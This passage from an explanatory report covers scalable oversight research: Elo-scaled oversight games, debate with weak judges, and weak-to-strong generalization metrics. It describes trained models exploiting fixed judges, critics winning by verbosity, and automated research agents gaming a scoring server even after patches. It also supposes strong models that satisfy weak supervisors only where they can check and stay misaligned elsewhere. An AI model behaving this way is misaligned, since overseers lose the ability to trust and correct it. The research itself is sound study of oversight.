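| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% |

For a general gap *G*, a supervisor's lead *L* at equal ability, and *n* equal steps, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is

[1 + 10^((*G*/*n* − *L*)/400)]^(−*n*).

Smaller steps therefore help only where judging has a fairly large advantage. With a 400-point gap, two steps beat one only if *L* is more than about 174 points. If the gap is less than about 241 points, two steps never beat one, however large *L* is. Developers need to know how much easier judging is than doing to tell whether a chain of supervisors is worthwhile, and *L* is one way to express that.

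Longer chains become more useful as the gap grows, provided the supervisor's lead is large. With a 1,000-point gap and a 2,000-point lead, a single step fails about once in 317 attempts, while a chain of six steps fails about once in 6,400. Nobody has measured a lead near that size, so these figures only illustrate what a chain could do if someone designed a task that strongly favoured the supervisor.

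Engels and colleagues applied the same method to the lines they had fitted for the four games. For each game, they chose the number of steps that gave the supervisor the best chance across a 400-point general gap.

| Game | Supervisor's rating as general Elo rises | Opponent's rating as general Elo rises | Success across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises faster than the opponent's | Rises | 13.5% |
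| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Roughly flat | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate of 51.7% is the highest of the games, but it is only 1.7 points better than guessing, because a judge who flips a coin wins a single debate half the time. Random players almost never win the other games, so a 13.5% success rate in Mafia reflects more skill than 51.7% in Debate.

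Wargames has the lowest success rate even though its slopes favour the supervisor. The slopes determine how the odds change as models improve, but a supervisor can start so far behind that good slopes don't help much over 400 points. Success rates fall further as the gap grows. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, a shorter online account by the same researchers, puts the chance of success near zero at gaps of around 1,000 points, although Debate stays near 50% because guessing is always possible.

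These success rates are far below the standards for other dangerous technologies. Engels and colleagues cite an American standard for nuclear reactors that limits the chance of core damage to less than 1 in 10,000 per year. To fail only once in 10,000 contests, a supervisor would need a lead of 1,600 Elo points. Supervision also has to work repeatedly. If every failure meant losing control permanently, and the chance of failure were 10% per generation of models, humans would have about an even chance of still being in control after six or seven generations.

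### When does debate help a weaker judge?

Researchers tested debate with weaker judges before anyone fitted Elo ratings to it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions about a passage that only the debaters could read. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further, according to the summary in Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. This is encouraging because more persuasive debaters might instead have misled a weak judge.

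*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone. Part of the earlier benefit had probably come from the debaters quoting a passage the judge could not read. Such quotes help a supervisor who has no time to read a long document, but they help less when the supervisor can read it and still cannot tell whether it is right.

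Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for a condition that would explain the mixed results. A strong model answered a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. They compared this with *consultancy*, where the strong model defends its answer without a critic. The table shows the difference between how often the debater and the judge could solve the problems alone, and how much debate changed the judge's score. The score, out of 100, gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong answers.

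| Task | Debater | Judge | Debater's lead in problems solved (percentage points) | Change in judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0 | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.7 | +15.7 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 13.2 | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 8.7 | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 8.5 | +7.3 to +14.0, depending on the prompt |

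The gap in solving ability does not predict the result. On the code problems, debate helped where the gap was smallest and had no effect where it was largest. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In the gpt-oss pairing, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge checked less often under debate. It had worked through the problem itself in 82% of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed under consultancy, but in only 31% under debate.

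Elasky and colleagues had only five pairings, so they only hypothesize that a stronger assistant improves a supervisor's judging when, and only when, the supervisor can use what the assistant knows. In the successful pairings, the main benefit was that judges accepted fewer wrong answers. A developer would want this, because accepting a wrong answer trains the model to repeat it.

Carro and colleagues also found mixed results when Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. Of two AI judges that started at almost the same accuracy, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be chance. Human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6%, a large gain but still not far above the 50% they would get by guessing between two statements.

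In all of these experiments, a judge assesses finished arguments. Training is a harder test, because the model can learn which errors the judge misses. For *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a smaller, frozen Gemini model as the judge. The model in training started slightly worse than the judge at the problems but soon overtook it, so the gap opened during the experiment.

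When the judge assessed solutions alone, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, even as the judge's scores for it kept rising. We would expect this when a model becomes more capable than a fixed supervisor. When a second copy of the model criticised each solution before the judge decided, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for much longer. Training on ground truth raised accuracy to 77.3%.

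Making the judge weaker caused the model to exploit it sooner, but an extra round of debate offset this. Elasky and colleagues, however, found that further rounds made no difference to a judge's verdicts on finished arguments, so extra rounds may matter only when a model is under pressure to exploit the judge. Debate also gave the critic a new way to exploit the judge. The critic won almost every time by writing more, whether or not the solution was correct, until the researchers limited the length of the critiques.

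### How far can the Elo results be trusted?

Engels and colleagues prompted every opponent in the four games to be deceptive. They would have preferred to train models to deceive, but they could not do so with the many proprietary models in their sample. A model that had learned to deceive in training might be much better at it. Some models are also reluctant opponents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to play Wargames so often that the researchers left it out. Kenton and colleagues found that a model instructed to behave badly still became more accurate when training rewarded it for persuading the judge, so a prompt may produce only a shallow kind of misalignment.

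General Elo is another weak point. Chatbot Arena voters choose the answers they like, so a model can gain votes through its style without getting better at finding flaws in code. Some supervisors' skill may not follow general capability at all. An error in a model's general rating moves the model sideways on the plot and can change the slope of the fitted line, on which the predictions depend.

The predictions for a 400-point gap also go well beyond the data, since the weakest and strongest models were only 274 points apart. They assume that the fitted lines stay straight, although the three-phase theory predicts that the lines will reach a plateau. The true rates are lower than predicted if the supervisors' line flattens first, and higher if the opponents' line does.

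The calculation for a chain of supervisors treats the steps as independent. In the two-step example above, where each step succeeds 76.0% of the time, this gives an overall chance of 57.7%. The chain would succeed 76.0% of the time if both steps always failed together, because the supervisors shared a blind spot, and only 52.0% of the time if they never failed together. The chance could be lower still if the first supervisor passed a model with a subtle fault that made it a poor supervisor, because the second step would then succeed less than 76.0% of the time.

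Winning one of these games is also not enough to continue a chain of supervisors. A supervisor who catches a flaw in Backdoor Code has good reason to reject the model that wrote it, but still has no trustworthy model to use for the next step. Developers would have to correct the model and check it again, and the games do not measure how often that works.

The researchers ran most of their experiments between February and April 2025, when GPT-4o was the strongest model they tested. The debate experiments from 2026 used much more capable models but did not include ratings of each model as both supervisor and opponent, so they cannot show whether the slopes have changed.

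## What is performance gap recovered, and how does it vary with the gap?

An oversight game ends with the supervisor's verdict. In practice, developers then train models on such verdicts, and a trained model can outperform its supervisor. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI measured this effect by having small language models supervise much larger ones. They called it *weak-to-strong generalization*, meaning that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels outperforms the weaker model.

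### The experiment

One of the researchers' datasets pairs science questions with proposed answers, and the task is to tell whether each answer is correct. They split the questions in half and trained three models.

1. The *weak supervisor* is a small model that learned from ground truth on the first half. It then labelled the second half, giving each answer a probability of being correct.
2. The *strong student* is a larger model that learned from those labels, mistakes included.
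3. The *strong ceiling* is another copy of the larger model that learned from ground truth. Its score stands for the best the larger model can do at the task.

They then tested all three on fresh questions with known answers. *Performance gap recovered* (PGR) is the share of the distance from the weak supervisor's score to the strong ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (strong student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

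Suppose a weak supervisor solves 50% of a set of chess puzzles, the student it trains solves 80%, and the strong ceiling is 90%. The student has gained 30 of the 40 points available, so PGR is 30/40 = 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student only matched its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as ground truth. PGR is negative if the student does worse than its supervisor.

Performance gap recovered (PGR) measures the fraction of the gap that training closes, not the size of the gap. The ability that weak supervision leaves unused is (1 − PGR) times the gap. If the gap doubles from 40 points to 80, PGR has to rise from 50% to 75% to keep the unused ability at 20 points.

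In the science example, the supervisor and the student both judge answers, so their scores are on the same scale and can be compared directly. But the experiment leaves out any advantage a supervisor gets when judging an answer is easier than producing one.

### Why a student can surpass its supervisor

Training rewards the student for matching the labels, so with unlimited labels it would copy the supervisor's mistakes too, and PGR would be zero. With limited labels, the student can outperform its supervisor because it learned far more in pretraining. A model that has read a great deal of science probably already represents the difference between true and false claims internally. The labels mainly show it which of the many distinctions it knows is relevant to the task. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops this idea mathematically, treating weak labels as a way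 to draw out features the strong model already has.

One experiment supports this explanation quite directly. Burns and colleagues found that fine-tuning a large model on weak labels, despite their flaws, made correct answers easier to read off the model's internal activity. Before the fine-tuning, a simple linear classifier trained on ground truth to read off those answers was right 72% of the time. Afterwards, the same kind of classifier was right 78% of the time, not far below the 82% that the model reached with full training on ground truth.

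How much the student improves depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. In a simplified version of the experiment, the researchers compared labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different ways. When the errors were random, the student could not predict them and became much more accurate than its labels. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's own features, the student could reproduce the supervisor's errors and barely improved. In an extreme test, the researchers wrote the supervisor's verdict into every question, which made it trivial to copy. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002.

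Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them, which is encouraging for wide gaps. But when the gap was wide, students' accuracy was also more likely to rise early in training and then fall as they learned the supervisor's errors. On one task this happened before the student had seen every label once, so adding labels may make the student less accurate. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites experiments by Busbridge and colleagues in which adding labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage, even when the gap between the models was large.

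### Opposite trends on different tasks

Burns and colleagues measured the gap as a ratio of pretraining compute. Their models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. PGR followed a different pattern on each of the three kinds of task they tested.

| Task | What the supervisor labels | PGR as the student grows | Typical PGR |
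|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Whether an answer is correct | Rises | Above 20% even at wide gaps, and often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | The best next move | Falls | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, and above 40% at some small gaps |
| Reward modelling | Which of two chatbot answers people prefer | Roughly flat | About 10%, and almost never above 20% |

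On chess puzzles, some students trained on labels from very weak supervisors did worse than the same models without puzzle training, so the labels masked ability the models already had.

These results suggest that PGR depends on more than the compute gap. The same compute ratio gave high PGR on one task and low PGR on another, and widening it raised PGR in some cases and lowered it in others. Even on the language tasks, widening the gap by making the student larger raised PGR, while widening it by making the supervisor smaller lowered PGR.

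The size of the gap does not determine PGR, even if we measure the gap in test scores instead of compute. Compute can be a poor measure, because a hundredfold increase might improve a model greatly at chess and only slightly at predicting people's preferences. But in reward modelling, the gap in test scores was small and PGR was still very low. Accuracy there stayed between roughly 60% and 72% for all the models.

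A better explanation may be that pretraining prepares models for some tasks more than others. Ordinary text is full of the distinctions a model needs to judge whether a sentence is positive or a claim is true, but not those it needs to predict which of two chatbot answers a paid reviewer will prefer. In a test of this explanation, first training the reward models on the text of the conversations, without the preferences, raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points. The low PGR without this extra training is still worrying, because reward modelling is the closest of the three tasks to what developers do when they align an assistant.

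### Training the student to trust itself

Students in the basic experiment copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. To discourage this, Burns and colleagues added a *confidence loss*, which rewards the student for standing by its own verdicts. It has the same effect as replacing each of the supervisor's labels with a mixture:

target = (1 − *α*) × supervisor's label + *α* × student's verdict

The student's verdict is 1 if it rates an answer above a cutoff and 0 otherwise. For the largest students, *α* rose to 0.75 early in training. At that value, if the supervisor gives an answer a 30% chance of being correct and the student's verdict is 1, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training pushes the student towards its own view.

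With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5. At small gaps, the method did slightly worse than ordinary training, which makes sense because a student that is barely better than its supervisor is less likely to be right when the two disagree.

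The method also benefited from a known proportion of correct answers. The researchers balanced the datasets so that about half the answers were correct, and they set the cutoff so that the student accepted exactly half of each batch. People supervising a superhuman model might not know the right proportion. The method is suited only to tasks with a few possible answers.

Later results for the confidence loss were less impressive. The research group EleutherAI had a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters supervise a Llama model with 8 billion. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of them, which is only weak evidence that it helps on a typical dataset. However, if compute grows with the square of a model's size, as EleutherAI assumes, the compute gap was a factor of about 256, and the original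 experiments had also found little benefit from the loss at gaps of that size.

The confidence loss did much worse when models had to write free text. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) scored models by how often evaluators preferred their answers on two instruction-following tests. After training with the confidence loss, one strong model's average score fell from 35.2 to 25.3 and another's from 26.5 to 16.0.

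### Crossing the gap in smaller steps

PGR on chess was high at small gaps and low at large ones, so Burns and colleagues tried crossing a large gap in several small steps. They placed two intermediate models between the weakest and the largest, and each model labelled new puzzles to train the next larger one. This method, called *bootstrapping*, is the training counterpart of nested scalable oversight.

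Bootstrapping worked well on chess. The student's accuracy kept improving as the gap widened, whereas with direct supervision it levelled off. Bootstrapping helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all in reward modelling.

The benefit depends on how PGR changes with the gap. For example, suppose the weakest model solves 20% of a set of puzzles, and three successively larger models have ceilings of 40%, 60% and 80%.

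| How PGR behaves | Largest model's score with direct supervision | Largest model's score with three steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% across the whole gap, 40% at each small step | 26% | 56% |
| 50% across the whole gap, 25% at each small step | 50% | 45% |

The first row resembles chess, and the second resembles the language tasks, where larger students recovered more of the gap. Developers planning a chain of supervisors therefore need to know which pattern their task follows, just as they need to know the supervisor's lead in an oversight game.

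The example assumes that a model trained on weak labels supervises as well as any other model with the same score. It may supervise worse, because its remaining mistakes are the ones it copied from its own supervisor, and the next student may easily copy them too.

### What later experiments found about the size of the gap

The original study also included a small experiment with images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students were two DINO models, which had been trained on images without labels. AlexNet classified 56.6% of the test images correctly. The weaker student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 57.8%. The stronger student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 41.5%. The stronger student was more accurate but fell further short of its ceiling.

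In *Co-Supervised Learning*, Liu and Alahi (2024) used similar models but kept the student fixed and varied how much training the supervisor received. PGR fell steadily as the supervisor got worse. They then replaced the single supervisor with up to eight specialists, each trained on a different group of image categories. For each image, they used the specialist label closest to the student's current guess and discarded labels that disagreed too strongly with the student. With eight specialists, PGR rose by more than 15 percentage points.

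This suggests that dividing the work can make up for part of a wide gap, as it does in a company where lawyers check contracts and engineers check code. But the method uses the student's own guesses to choose which specialist to believe. That is reasonable for an image classifier, but dangerous for a model that might steer its work towards the reviewer least likely to object.

Results on language are more mixed. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained the same 14-billion-parameter student under two supervisors, GPT-2 and a stronger 1.8-billion-parameter model. Their three datasets cover science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) and commonsense reading (CosmosQA).

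| Dataset | Supervisor | Gap to the strong ceiling (points) | PGR with ordinary training | PGR with the confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | GPT-2 | 28.7 | 46.0% | 61.0% |
| SciQ | Qwen-1.8B | 9.6 | 44.8% | 59.4% |
| BoolQ | GPT-2 | 25.0 | 3.9% | −10.8% |
| BoolQ | Qwen-1.8B | 11.0 | 17.6% | 32.9% |
| CosmosQA | GPT-2 | 22.6 | 21.4% | 27.5% |
| CosmosQA | Qwen-1.8B | 10.6 | 21.2% | 20.9% |

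On SciQ and CosmosQA, more than doubling the gap hardly changed PGR under ordinary training. On BoolQ, the same change cut PGR by more than three quarters, and training with the confidence loss left the student worse than GPT-2. The choice of dataset mattered at least as much as the gap. Even where PGR hardly changed, the wider gap left the student further below its ceiling. On SciQ, the shortfall was 15.5 points with GPT-2 as supervisor and 5.3 points with the stronger supervisor.

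Lang and colleagues also used other datasets with ground truth to train the student to predict whether it knew the answer to a question. They then trained the student on its own answer when it was confident, and otherwise on an adjusted version of the supervisor's label. This method beat ordinary training on all three datasets, but PGR was lower at the wider gap on each of them.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* tested gaps between models that write free text. Its method compares a weak model before and after alignment, then generates answers from the words that alignment made more likely. A strong model trained on these answers learns what alignment changed and picks up less of the weak model's general weaknesses. The method raised two strong models' average scores from 35.2 to 52.7 and from 26.5 to 41.6. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also transfers the difference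 between two models, because imitating a weak model directly would limit the strong model.

Under the contrastive method, students gained more from supervisors closer to their own size. A 7-billion-parameter student improved more with a supervisor of its own size than with a 1.5-billion-parameter one. But larger students also gained more. A 7-billion-parameter student gained more from a 3-billion-parameter supervisor than a 3-billion-parameter student did from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The student is about twice the supervisor's size in both of those pairs, so the difference must come from something else, perhaps the greater absolute capability of the larger pair. The study reports how often evaluators preferred each model's answers and has no strong ceiling, so it cannot show whether PGR changed in the same way.

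### Predicting the gain from how the models differ

If the size of the gap does not determine PGR, a more detailed comparison of the two models might. One line of theory starts from how much the student disagrees with its supervisor after training. In a simple case, the student fits a linear function to its internal features, and those features are rich enough to express the truth. With unlimited data, its mean squared error is then at most

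supervisor's error − mean squared disagreement between student and supervisor.

If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the student's disagreement with it is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.20 - 0.05 = 0.15. A student that always agrees with its supervisor has not improved on it. Disagreement is easy to measure without ground truth, so the bound is attractive for supervising superhuman models. But it holds only if the student's features are good enough, because a student with bad features can disagree with its supervisor and be wrong.

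Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, also consider the weak model's features. They examine what the strong model could learn from ground truth that the weak model cannot learn at all. Suppose a code change is acceptable only if it works and does not leak customer data, and the weak supervisor cannot represent leaks. Its labels contain no information about leaks, so the student cannot learn about leaks from them, though it could from ground truth. The more the right answer depends on what the strong model can learn and the weak model cannot, the further the student falls short of its ceiling.

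The same theory explains how the student can outperform its supervisor. Some of the supervisor's mistakes come from quirks that have no clear counterpart among the student's main features. The student may memorise these mistakes on the training examples without repeating them on new examples.

Xue and colleagues used this theory to derive a measure of the mismatch between two models' internal features. It needs no task labels, and it predicted trends in the student's performance in experiments with 52 language models. It is a more promising way to forecast the result of weak supervision than a compute ratio, but it requires access to both models' internals, and nobody can calculate it for a human supervisor.

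### Criticising answers instead of labelling them

All of these experiments require the weak supervisor to provide a label or an example answer, which is hard to do for a task it cannot perform. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires only criticism. The strong model answers a question, the weak model comments on the answer, and the strong model revises it. Even a comment as vague as "this ignores a special case" might be useful. Similarly, a manager who could not write billing code might still be able to ask how it handles refunds.

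A critic with 3.8 billion parameters raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on an instruction-following test from 61.6% to 72.1%. On difficult science questions, the score rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%. In mathematics, a critic that solved 40% of the problems by itself raised a stronger model's score from 71.7% to 75.0%, or two more problems out of 60.

Some of this gain probably came simply from revising the answer. The researchers did not test the strong model revising without criticism, but they did give it harmful criticisms, which had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one. Its score for following instructions still rose to 68.3%. The quality of the criticism mattered more on the science questions. When the strong model had 16 attempts at each question, at least one attempt was right on 83.8% of questions without criticism, 90.4% with ordinary criticism, and 83.3% with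 harmful criticism.

Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to answer as if it had received the criticism. Its average score for following instructions rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On science questions, its score rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of the run. They kept a criticism only if the revised answer was correct, which required ground truth. On a task that nobody can score, developers would need another way to filter out bad criticism. The study also did not vary the gap between critic and model, so it is unclear whether criticism stays useful for longer than labels do as models improve.

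### How the experiments differ from supervising a superhuman model

The mistakes of a small language model are a questionable stand-in for human mistakes. Models learn from so much human writing that a superhuman model would probably be very good at predicting what a person would say, including the errors. Burns and colleagues, however, found that their larger students were surprisingly bad at imitating small models. If a superhuman model can imitate people easily, its PGR could be closer to the result of the test with the supervisor's verdict written into the question, which was almost zero.

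Their students may also have had an unfair advantage, because pretraining had shown them many examples of people doing similar tasks well, and no such examples exist for abilities beyond human level. The DINO students are partial evidence against this, since they had never seen an image label and still recovered 41.5% and 57.8% of the gap. But they were only learning to name objects in pictures, which people can do easily.

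In reward modelling, the researchers also left out the last stage of alignment, which is training an assistant to score highly with the student. They measured only how accurately the student predicted preferences. A student with a high PGR on ordinary answers could still give high scores to unusual bad answers, which an assistant would learn to produce.

Finally, the student in these experiments is not trying to mislead anyone. Burns and colleagues assume this because they expect a newly pretrained model to be knowledgeable but not to pursue long-term goals. A model with its own goals might learn which questions its supervisor can check, answer those honestly, and behave differently on the rest. Jin and colleagues cite 2025 work by Yang and colleagues that found a similar pattern, in which strong models satisfied a weak supervisor on matters it understood but remained misaligned on matters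 it did not. In an experiment, testing against ground truth would reveal the difference, and PGR would fall. Developers supervising a superhuman model would have only the supervisor's labels, and the model would look well aligned when judged by them.

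## Can performance gap recovered be compared across model generations?

PGR can stay the same across model generations while weak supervision leaves more performance unrecovered. If a developer measures a PGR of 0.8 for three generations, for example, weak supervision may seem to work as well on the newest model as on the oldest, even if the shortfall has grown. PGR can also rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the capability gap.

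### The same PGR can leave a growing shortfall

If PGR stays constant while the gap between the supervisor and the student's ceiling widens, the student falls further below its ceiling. In this example, the supervisor scores 60% and PGR is 0.8 in both generations.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's score | 60% | 60% |
| Strong ceiling | 70% | 95% |
| Gap | 10 points | 35 points |
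| Student's score | 68% | 88% |
| Shortfall from the ceiling | 2 points | 7 points |

The older model gets 32% of the questions wrong, and perfect supervision would only have reduced this to 30%. The newer model gets 12% wrong but would have got only 5% wrong with perfect supervision, so more than half of its errors come from the weak supervision.

Someone who only wants accurate answers would still choose the newer model. The shortfall matters more for alignment, because it represents ability the model has but does not apply to the task.

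PGR also depends on the supervisor's own score. If a student scores 85% against a ceiling of 90%, PGR is 0.5 with a supervisor at 80% and 0.83 with a supervisor at 60%. The second result is more impressive, since a worse supervisor produced an equally good student, but both students fall 5 points short of the ceiling. If developers use each model to supervise the next, the supervisor changes with every generation, so PGR could change even if the shortfall stayed the same.

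### Small gaps make PGR unstable

A model may score only slightly better than its predecessor on a given task, and a small gap makes PGR more sensitive to noise. One point of noise in the student's score changes PGR by 0.5 if the gap is 2 points, but by only 0.05 if the gap is 20 points. That much noise is ordinary, since on a test of 1,000 questions, the score of a model that gets about 80% right has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

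Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with reward models in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. They used a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to supervise one with 8 billion on six datasets of preferences between chatbot answers. The table shows their results for ordinary training on weak labels, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Supervisor | Strong ceiling | Gap (points) | Student's gain over supervisor (points) | PGR |
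|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 75.74% | 79.23% | 3.49 | −3.06 | −88% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 71.05% | 71.31% | 0.26 | +0.45 | 173% |
| UltraFeedback | 76.97% | 77.43% | 0.46 | −0.41 | −89% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 71.80% | 72.72% | 0.92 | +1.48 | 161% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 87.97% | 88.05% | 0.08 | +0.82 | 1,025% |
| RAIL | 89.31% | 91.98% | 2.67 | −0.51 | −19% |

On PKU-SafeRLHF, the supervisor scored 0.08 points below the ceiling, a difference of one test pair out of 1,222. Both scores varied by about half a point between runs, so the gap could easily have been negative. Another training method gained 3.4 points on the same dataset, which gave it a PGR of 4,200%.

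Averaging PGRs across datasets does not help. The mean of the six PGRs is 194%, even though the students were on average 0.2 points worse than their supervisors, because the dataset with the smallest gap dominates the mean. Dividing the total gain by the total gap gives a PGR of −16%, which is a much better summary.

The table also shows that the gap between two models depends on the preference data used to measure it. The same pair was 3.49 points apart on one set and 0.08 on another, although both sets record which of two answers is more helpful or less harmful.

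Le and colleagues warn that PGR can take extreme values when the gap is small, and they also report how many points students fall below the ceiling. Across two model families, students given ordinary training averaged 1.0 point below the ceiling on the kind of data they had trained on. On other preference datasets, the same students averaged 6.4 points below a strong model trained on ground truth for the new dataset. The weak labels accounted for only 1.15 of those points. A student trained on ground truth from the original dataset would also have lost the other 5.2.

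### PGR quadrupled while the models stayed the same

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues kept both models fixed and varied the training method. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, a chatbot with half a billion parameters. The student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 4 billion parameters and had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The researchers chose this pair because the gap between the models was substantial, the supervisor did better than chance, and each training run took less than two hours.

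The task was to pick the better of two chatbot answers. The training examples came from two preference datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The test used new examples from those datasets and examples from two others, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best PGR was 0.23. Then nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 took over, each with its own workspace and a deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. The agents came up with methods, ran experiments, shared results on a forum, and sent their predictions to a server that returned a PGR. After five more days and a combined 800 hours of work, their best PGR was 0.97. The agents and their experiments cost about $18,000.

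| Method | PGR |
|---|---|
| Best of the four earlier methods | 0.23 |
| Train first on the labels the supervisor is most confident about, then on all of them | 0.68 |
| Train only on the half of the labels that best fit the student's internal representation of the examples | 0.75 |
| Estimate where the supervisor tends to be wrong, and use the student's own judgment to correct the labels | 0.78 |
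| The agents' best method | 0.97 |

PGR also depended on how the researchers organised the search. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that agents given separate starting directions reached more than four times the human PGR, while agents without them soon converged on similar ideas and reached almost three times.

The supervisor and student were the same throughout, so the gap between them cannot explain why PGR quadrupled. PGR depends on the training method as well as the two models. If a developer reports 0.4 for one generation and 0.6 for the next, the gap may have become easier to close, or someone may have found a better way to train on weak labels.

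Using the same method for every generation would remove one source of confusion, but a method can suit some models better than others. Wen and colleagues found that approaches based on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed with their small models, though they think these might work with more capable ones. Burns and colleagues' confidence loss likewise helped when the gap between supervisor and model was wide but was slightly harmful when it was narrow.

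Small choices within a method also affect PGR. Burns and colleagues tried stopping the student's training at the best point, which they could identify only by checking against ground truth. This raised PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on language tasks.

### Did the improvement carry over?

Wen and colleagues took two of the agents' ideas from the chat task and applied them to two new tasks, checking answers to mathematics problems and checking code. They let themselves adjust settings but not change the methods. The better idea reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human result on code. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's judgments from before training, which were much less accurate for code.

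They also tried an idea on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a set of preferences about helpfulness. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes the idea as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the label-correcting method that had scored 0.78 on the small models. The method that scored 0.97 may therefore never have been tested on the production system.

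The method used the model's own preference between answer A and answer B to correct the supervisor's labels. Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to these preferences being too weak on production data to correct much. They suspect that they failed to draw out what the model knew, because they asked for an immediate choice and did not let the model reason first. This is plausible, but they have not tested it. They also acknowledge that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data on which the agents found them.

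It is hard to say how bad the production result was in terms of PGR, because Wen and colleagues report the gain in points without giving a supervisor's score or a strong ceiling. A gain of half a point would be a PGR of 0.5 if the gap between those two scores was one point, and 0.05 if it was ten.

The agents also gamed the scoring by raising their PGR in ways that had nothing to do with learning from a weak supervisor. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the system. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries involved.

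Luck can inflate the best score even when nobody cheats. The agents could submit as many predictions as they liked, and the highest of many noisy scores usually overstates true performance. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, give this warning about a later experiment, whose winning method was the best of roughly 150. If 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved each PGR by 0.1, the best would look about 0.26 better than it was. Luck is unlikely to explain most of the improvement in Anthropic's first experiment, given the PGR of 0.94 on mathematics.

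All this makes changes in PGR across model generations harder to interpret. PGR will probably rise if a developer uses increasingly capable agents to search for training methods, partly because the agents get better at finding good methods and perhaps also because they get better at gaming the score.

### What a PGR above 100% means

Students sometimes beat the strong ceiling, so it cannot literally be "everything the strong model knows", which is how Burns and colleagues intuitively describe it.

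In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters supervise one with 70 billion on school mathematics problems. The smaller model wrote ten solutions to each problem, and the researchers kept only the problems on which most of its answers agreed. After training on these, the larger model wrote its own solutions to the discarded problems, and the researchers again kept those with consistent answers. They then went back to the original version of the larger model and trained it on both sets.

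The supervisor scored 74.8% and the strong ceiling was 80.4%. The final student scored 81.5%, a PGR of 120.5%. PGR was 121.3% on a harder set of problems and 126.8% with a pair of DeepSeek models.

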